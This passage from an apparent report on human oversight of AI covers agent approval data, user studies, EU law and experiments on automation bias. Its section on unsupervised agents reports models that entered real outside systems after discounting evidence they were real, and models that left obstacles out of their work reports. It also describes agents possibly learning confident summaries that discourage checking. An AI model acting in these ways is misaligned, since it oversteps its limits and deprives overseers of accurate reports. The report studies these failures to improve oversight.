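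Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again before running a certain kind of command.

### When agents stop to ask

Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. This lets the user make the kind of decision that the farm analysts mostly left to the agent, if the agent presents the options fairly. Only 11 percent of stops were to get approval before an action. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments, and the frequency of its questions doesn't show whether it does.

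Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. An AI model classified the actions from limited context and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73 percent.

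Even if only 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, the risk adds up over a long task. If irreversible actions came up at random, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one. They probably cluster in certain tasks, because an agent that answers customers sends many emails while one that edits code may send none. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and programmers can often test a change and undo it. The share of irreversible actions could be higher in fields where people can't do this.

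Anthropic also found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. But a long task can still contain a few actions that are worth delaying for a person's answer, even if most are not.

### Which actions people want to approve

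*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) examined which actions users want an agent to ask about. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks. They rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
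| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers had classed the submission check as the highest-stakes task, yet students trusted the agent with it about as much as with finding a deadline. They trusted it least with the email, where the stakes were only moderate. The agent identified the file to submit but left the student to act on it, whereas it sent the email without showing the student first. All 20 students raised this concern, including one who had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text.

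Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where users accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without asking. This also happened when the action was harmless. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without telling them.

The email's quality may explain more of the reaction than this account allows, because students also rated it the least successful of the five tasks. Unlike the submission check, the email couldn't be undone, would be seen by a professor, and could embarrass the student if it was clumsy. Pochampally and colleagues accept that they can't separate these causes. Their narrower conclusion, that high stakes alone don't make people want to approve an action, is sound. A system that asked for approval only when the stakes were high would have sent the email without asking and paused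 for approval before the harmless file check.

The students' preferences also fit poorly with what users of Claude Code do. In a survey after the tasks, the students strongly agreed that they would prefer to approve important actions (an average of 4.60 out of 5). But they had made only a few decisions with the agent, in a single 45-minute session. Programmers who have answered hundreds of approval requests may want the same protection and still approve most of them without careful review.

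### Finishing work without understanding it

People need to understand an agent's work to review it, and those who delegate more may understand less. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The participants worked with a coding agent and described their thoughts aloud.

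The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute, and the agent tended to build it from the same facts it then used to make predictions. For example, it might label people who attend few meetings as leavers, then use meeting attendance to predict who will leave. Such a model can be more than 90 percent accurate on those labels and still be useless for predicting who will actually leave. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work.

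Ma and colleagues divided the participants into eight experts and 12 novices, based on their experience and confidence in data science. The novices' work was more complete on average, but they scored only 22 percent on questions about what they had built, compared with 51 percent for the experts. Only two participants, both experts, recognised the circular reasoning in their model. Two novice designers finished every part of the task but scored zero for understanding, and one of them said that completing the task well was a different question.

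Expertise helped only if people used it. Three experts also scored zero, and those with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. One gave all the work to several agents at once and ran out of time to read the result.

Participants who had been more comfortable delegating to AI were more confident in the work they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid than other participants'. Their confidence was therefore a better guide to their attitude to AI than to the quality of their work.

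The seven participants who understood their work best had completed 30 percent of the task on average, compared with 76 percent for the other 11 whose understanding the researchers could score. The time limit probably explains some of this gap, since reading code left less time to finish the task. The company normally gave job applicants several days for the same task, though without AI. Because the study included just 20 people from one company, Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Still, unlike the farm trial, the experiment included a definite mistake that participants could make, and most people who got far enough to make it did so.

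### How agents behave when nobody is watching

When users neither approve each action nor follow the work, the outcome depends on how the agent handles situations nobody anticipated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models entered real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The assessment found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

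People made the first mistake by giving the models false information and a connection to real systems. But the models then acted on what they had been told despite contrary evidence, much as people do when they have strong automation bias. Being fairly sure was not enough, as the threshold for acting under known risks shows. If intruding on a real system is 1,000 times as bad as pausing unnecessarily, an agent should stop and ask whenever the chance that the system is real exceeds about 0.1 percent. An agent that is 99 percent sure it is in a simulation should therefore still stop, because the remaining 1 percent chance is ten times that threshold.

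In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to take special care with potentially destructive actions, because pausing for a person's confirmation is generally most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Otherwise, the model should look for ways to avoid delay during long tasks, such as by making its choices easy to reverse. Anthropic also asks it to be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real. In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks its models to stay within an agreed scope of action, which can include rules on when to pause for approval. It also asks them to limit side effects and tell users about them.

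These documents describe what developers want, and the security tests show that a model can fall short of it. A rule about pausing before destructive actions has no effect if the agent wrongly treats all its actions as harmless. Stopping to ask about unclear instructions also doesn't protect anyone from clear but improper ones, which models followed far more readily than people did in the die-roll experiments.

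Agents can also give users a misleading account of finished work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that these two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

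This kind of omission is hard to catch because nothing in the report looks wrong. If the shop's agent couldn't open one week's file of refund requests and didn't mention it, the owner would read that the complaints were settled and have no reason to look further. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, points out that someone who hands over a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it accessed and whether the results can be reproduced. The shop owner would similarly need to know which emails the agent read, which payments it made, which accounts it merged and what it couldn't do.

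## Rules for human oversight and attempts to make it work

The shop owner could have stopped the agent at any time, but lacked the information to know when to. Laws on high-stakes automation try to prevent this by requiring the people who supervise a machine to have the authority to stop it and the means to understand it.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. The companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU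 law to name a cognitive bias.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from faces or other biometric data. Article 14 forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. If each person misses 40 percent of false matches, and their errors are independent, only 16 percent get past both. But the second check may catch few additional errors if the same resemblance misleads both people.

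None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It also weakens a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

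Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. An organisation can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making decisions that count as automated under the GDPR.

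The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It relies on realistic testing, operator training and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use, rather than requiring a person to approve each shot.

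All three rules assume that a person with enough information and authority will catch the machine's errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that every legal regime it examines relies on human oversight, then describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) that casts doubt on such oversight. Participants read pretrial case files with or without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made them more racially disparate.

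### Whether oversight rules do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't perform the oversight the policies require, and that this makes matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that would struggle to defend an inaccurate risk score can say that a judge always has the last word. If the score then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the judge. Green proposed that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show that it is suitable for the decision and that their form of oversight works.

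Laux and Ruschemeier object to the AI Act's wording, which makes the provider responsible for making supervisors aware of automation bias, even though the bias also depends on workload, training and time pressure, which the deployer (the organisation using the system) controls. The Act requires deployers to choose competent supervisors and support them, but this requirement does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the two duties together, but they see a considerable risk that providers will just add a notice to the instructions.

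The duty would also be hard to enforce. A court usually examines one decision, and one decision seldom shows that someone was biased. Experts could check whether supervisors had approved cases within seconds, as analysts reportedly approved Lavender's target lists. But proving that a decision was wrong requires knowing the right answer, and in a court case another legal procedure may be the only way to establish it.

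Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion. Providers might therefore encourage supervisors to doubt a system too much, which would harm the people it would have judged correctly. This concern is realistic, because clinicians in the Kenyan clinics ignored good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. A campaign against automation bias there would have addressed the smaller problem. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases.

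Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the criticism to AI agents. A user has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, following a long plan and anticipating its side effects, often faster than anyone could read the agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues argue that doing this for long periods wears down the attention and skill it requires, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train an agent on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, and the agent learns to write confident summaries that discourage checking.

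Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests, which supports the claim about attention. The claim about skill has weaker support, because the drop in detection among Polish endoscopists has several other possible explanations. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk but don't show that it has happened.

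They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan that is already under way. Agents are also changing quickly, so users may have little time to learn one agent's weaknesses before a new one replaces it.

### Accountability and appeal

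Defenders of human review can accept that it catches few errors and still want it, because it identifies someone who must answer for the decision. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* makes this argument about approvals in research. Experts may share biases or overlook mistakes, but an approval step gives someone a chance to inspect the assumptions and evidence before the work continues. Baum, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, also connect oversight to responsibility in the sense of answerability.

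Human review makes someone accountable only if the reviewer could have decided differently. A clerk with ten seconds per case can sign a decision but can't explain it. Holding that clerk responsible would create what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Naming the official who chose the system and set the clerk's workload would do more for accountability.

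Appeals are easier to defend on grounds of accuracy, because the person affected often knows something the system doesn't. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2 percent of them wrong. If half of the 2,000 people it wronged appeal, along with 1 percent of everyone else, there will be 1,980 appeals, and about half will be justified, compared with an error in one of every 50 decisions overall. Appeals are a form of selective review in which the people affected choose the cases.

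People seldom appeal against errors in their favour, and some who are wronged don't appeal either. People who don't understand a decision, like many who received Robodebt letters, will struggle to challenge it. An appeal also comes too late if the harm is permanent, so it can't replace a check before a missile launch.

### How reviewers respond to an AI's judgment

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether professionals correct a mistake less readily when they think an AI made it. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. For some teachers the fair grade was 8, making the 5 too harsh, and for others it was 2, making the 5 too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the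 5 to a colleague or an AI, then asked the teachers what grade they would give.

| Average distance from the fair grade | Grade attributed to a colleague | Grade attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original grade too harsh | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Original grade too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the original grade was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22 percent, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted difference was 0.20 points. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

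Whether the grade was attributed to the AI or a colleague mattered less than the teachers' general reluctance to correct it. A teacher who left the harsh grade of 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. Even when the grade supposedly came from a colleague, teachers were still 1.39 points off on average, nearly half the original error. An organisation that replaced the AI with a human grader would still need a better way of reviewing grades.

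Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. This explanation is doubtful, because they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may also reflect what the teachers had just done. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had advanced degrees or were confident with technology, but the evidence that these groups differed from others is weak.

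In hiring, an AI's bias may be invisible in any single decision. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with one that had no racial preference, people chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time. The recommendations influenced even some people who considered them poor or unimportant.

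Each choice was defensible, because the candidates were equally qualified. The discrimination showed only across many choices, so a reviewer who approves one shortlist at a time can't see it. Even a set of results may be ambiguous. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent the provider promised, but one more invitation to a woman would have closed the gap. An employer needs someone to check the totals over months as well as the individual decisions.

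Wilson and colleagues also found that people who took a test of unconscious associations beforehand were up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit stereotypes about race and status. This effect was modest compared with the AI's influence.

### Warning people about errors

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong about the ten that had one particular 60–40 mix of colours. The researchers then switched the AI off to see whether people would repeat its mistake.

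| What participants were told | Errors on this kind of sample with the AI | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: 80% of the advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Experiment 2: AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | about 14% |
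| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: same warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend giving an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. The averages favored the error rate, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third while the AI was on. Once the AI was off, people who had received the warning made fewer errors than those who had not, but this difference was not significant either.

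In the third experiment, the AI's advice raised the error rate from 4 to 35 percent among people who received no warning, and the warning reduced that increase by only 3 percentage points. Lack of awareness can't fully explain these errors, because more than 80 percent of the people with AI advice said they had noticed errors in it, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20 percent, close to the true 17. A provider could therefore make supervisors aware that an AI is fallible, as the AI Act comes close to requiring, without making them much better at catching its errors.

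### Paying people to think for themselves

People may also follow an AI because checking it isn't worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, first posted in November 2025, express this as a rule. Let P_AI and P_H be the probabilities that the AI and the person are right, λ the cost of the person's effort, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. Someone who cares only about their own payoff will accept the AI's answer if

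P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a person working alone would be right 80 percent of the time, earns 6 pence for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and values the effort of working it out at 1 penny. That person should accept any AI answer that is at least 63 percent likely to be right. If a correct answer earned 60 pence, the threshold would rise to 78 percent. Overreliance can therefore be sensible for a worker even though it is bad for the employer. A bonus of 1.25 pence for each correct independent answer, which is the 1-penny effort cost divided by the 80 percent chance of being right, would remove the conflict.

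Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or work on their own. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for solving any photograph independently. The last group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for an independent answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

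| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance but barely changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with groups of 60. With groups that size, the overall difference of 0.09 standard deviations would normally give a p-value of about 0.6. Even the 7.4-point gain on photographs where people outperform the AI could be due to chance if the test counted each person once.

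The bonus on every photograph also rewarded people for pretending to work independently. Participants in that group chose to solve a photograph and then gave the AI's answer 45 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the group without a bonus. Some had probably reached the same answer on their own, but others wrote that they had done it for the money. An employer who measured independence by how often staff declined the AI's answer would have badly overestimated it.

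### Explanations, confidence and planted errors

Explanations are supposed to help people recognise bad advice, but experiments have had mixed results. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Explanations can help when they make an error easy to see, as the highlighted path did in the maze experiment. An explanation that only makes an answer sound more plausible may make errors harder to notice.

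People can use an AI's confidence figures to decide which answers to check. In Holstein and colleagues' group without a bonus, people accepted 73 percent of the AI's answers on photographs where it outperforms people, and only 22 percent where people outperform it. They could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, but everyone saw the confidence figures, so the experiment can't show how much the figures helped. People may also stop checking answers when the AI is confident but wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, which saves time only if its confidence is justified.

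Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the reviewer catches them. Airports already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the insurer's clerk caught 20 of 50 planted errors, the clerk's true catch rate would probably be between a quarter and just over half. At $4 per review, the test would cost the insurer $200.

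Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common. If the software were wrong in 100 of 100,000 claims, adding 1,000 planted errors would raise the rate the clerk sees from one in every 1,000 claims to about one in every 90. But a clerk who expects more errors may also see some that aren't there. If the share of correct outputs that the clerk wrongly changes rose from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, that would add about 100 mistakes, as many as the software makes.

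Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors to improve attention, but they don't test the method. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed that planted errors can measure attention, but it wasn't designed to find out whether they improve it. Mitchell and colleagues also leave several of their other proposals untested, such as compulsory breaks, rotating staff between tasks and regular practice without AI.

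### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Cheap to display, but may make people reject good advice | An invented disease that people could diagnose almost perfectly alone |
| Bonuses for independent answers | Slower work, more mental effort and some gaming | Distorted photographs |
| Explanations | Time to read them, and misplaced trust if they are wrong | Mazes, law-school test questions and other tasks |
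| Displayed confidence | Regular checks that the figures are accurate | Mostly photographs and factual statements |
| Judging before seeing the advice | A full human judgment in every case | Recorded heart sounds, where it didn't help |
| Planted errors | Extra reviews, and monitoring that staff may resent | Attention to commands that could do no harm |

Paying people a bonus where the AI is unsure may slow them down enough to cancel out the gain in accuracy. People who earned this bonus classified an average of 23.6 photographs in five minutes, compared with 25.4 for people without a bonus. Given their accuracy, that is about 15.4 correct answers instead of 16.3. Working more slowly might be worthwhile for a radiologist, for whom missing a tumour matters more than getting through fewer scans, but not for someone sorting holiday pictures.

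In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, warnings didn't seem to make people do worse on samples the AI got right, but those people could see the right answer for themselves. A doctor who can't tell whether advice is good may respond to a warning by rejecting more advice, both good and bad.

Review can also use up the time automation was supposed to save. In a British trial of AI marking, universities found that keeping academics in charge was complicated and might save no time in the long run, according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026). Selective automation reduces the time spent on review by limiting it to doubtful cases, but the GDPR may not allow this where the unreviewed decisions seriously affect people.

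None of these experiments tested a remedy on real decisions about someone's health, liberty or life. Even the heart-sound study, which used physicians and medical students, involved no patients. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same problem in research on oversight generally, which consists largely of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. With an easy task, researchers can show that people follow advice they could have seen was wrong, but not whether a remedy helps someone who has no quick way to tell if the advice is wrong.

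Ways to improve human oversight could be tested better. Researchers have already randomised access to AI advice in Kenyan clinics and American child-protection agencies, with real patients and families. A hospital or agency could test a remedy the same way, by giving half of its reviewers, chosen at random, a warning or a confidence figure and having experts recheck a sample of decisions from both groups. Organisations that use stand-alone high-risk AI systems in the EU have about a year to run such trials before they must show that their oversight is effective.
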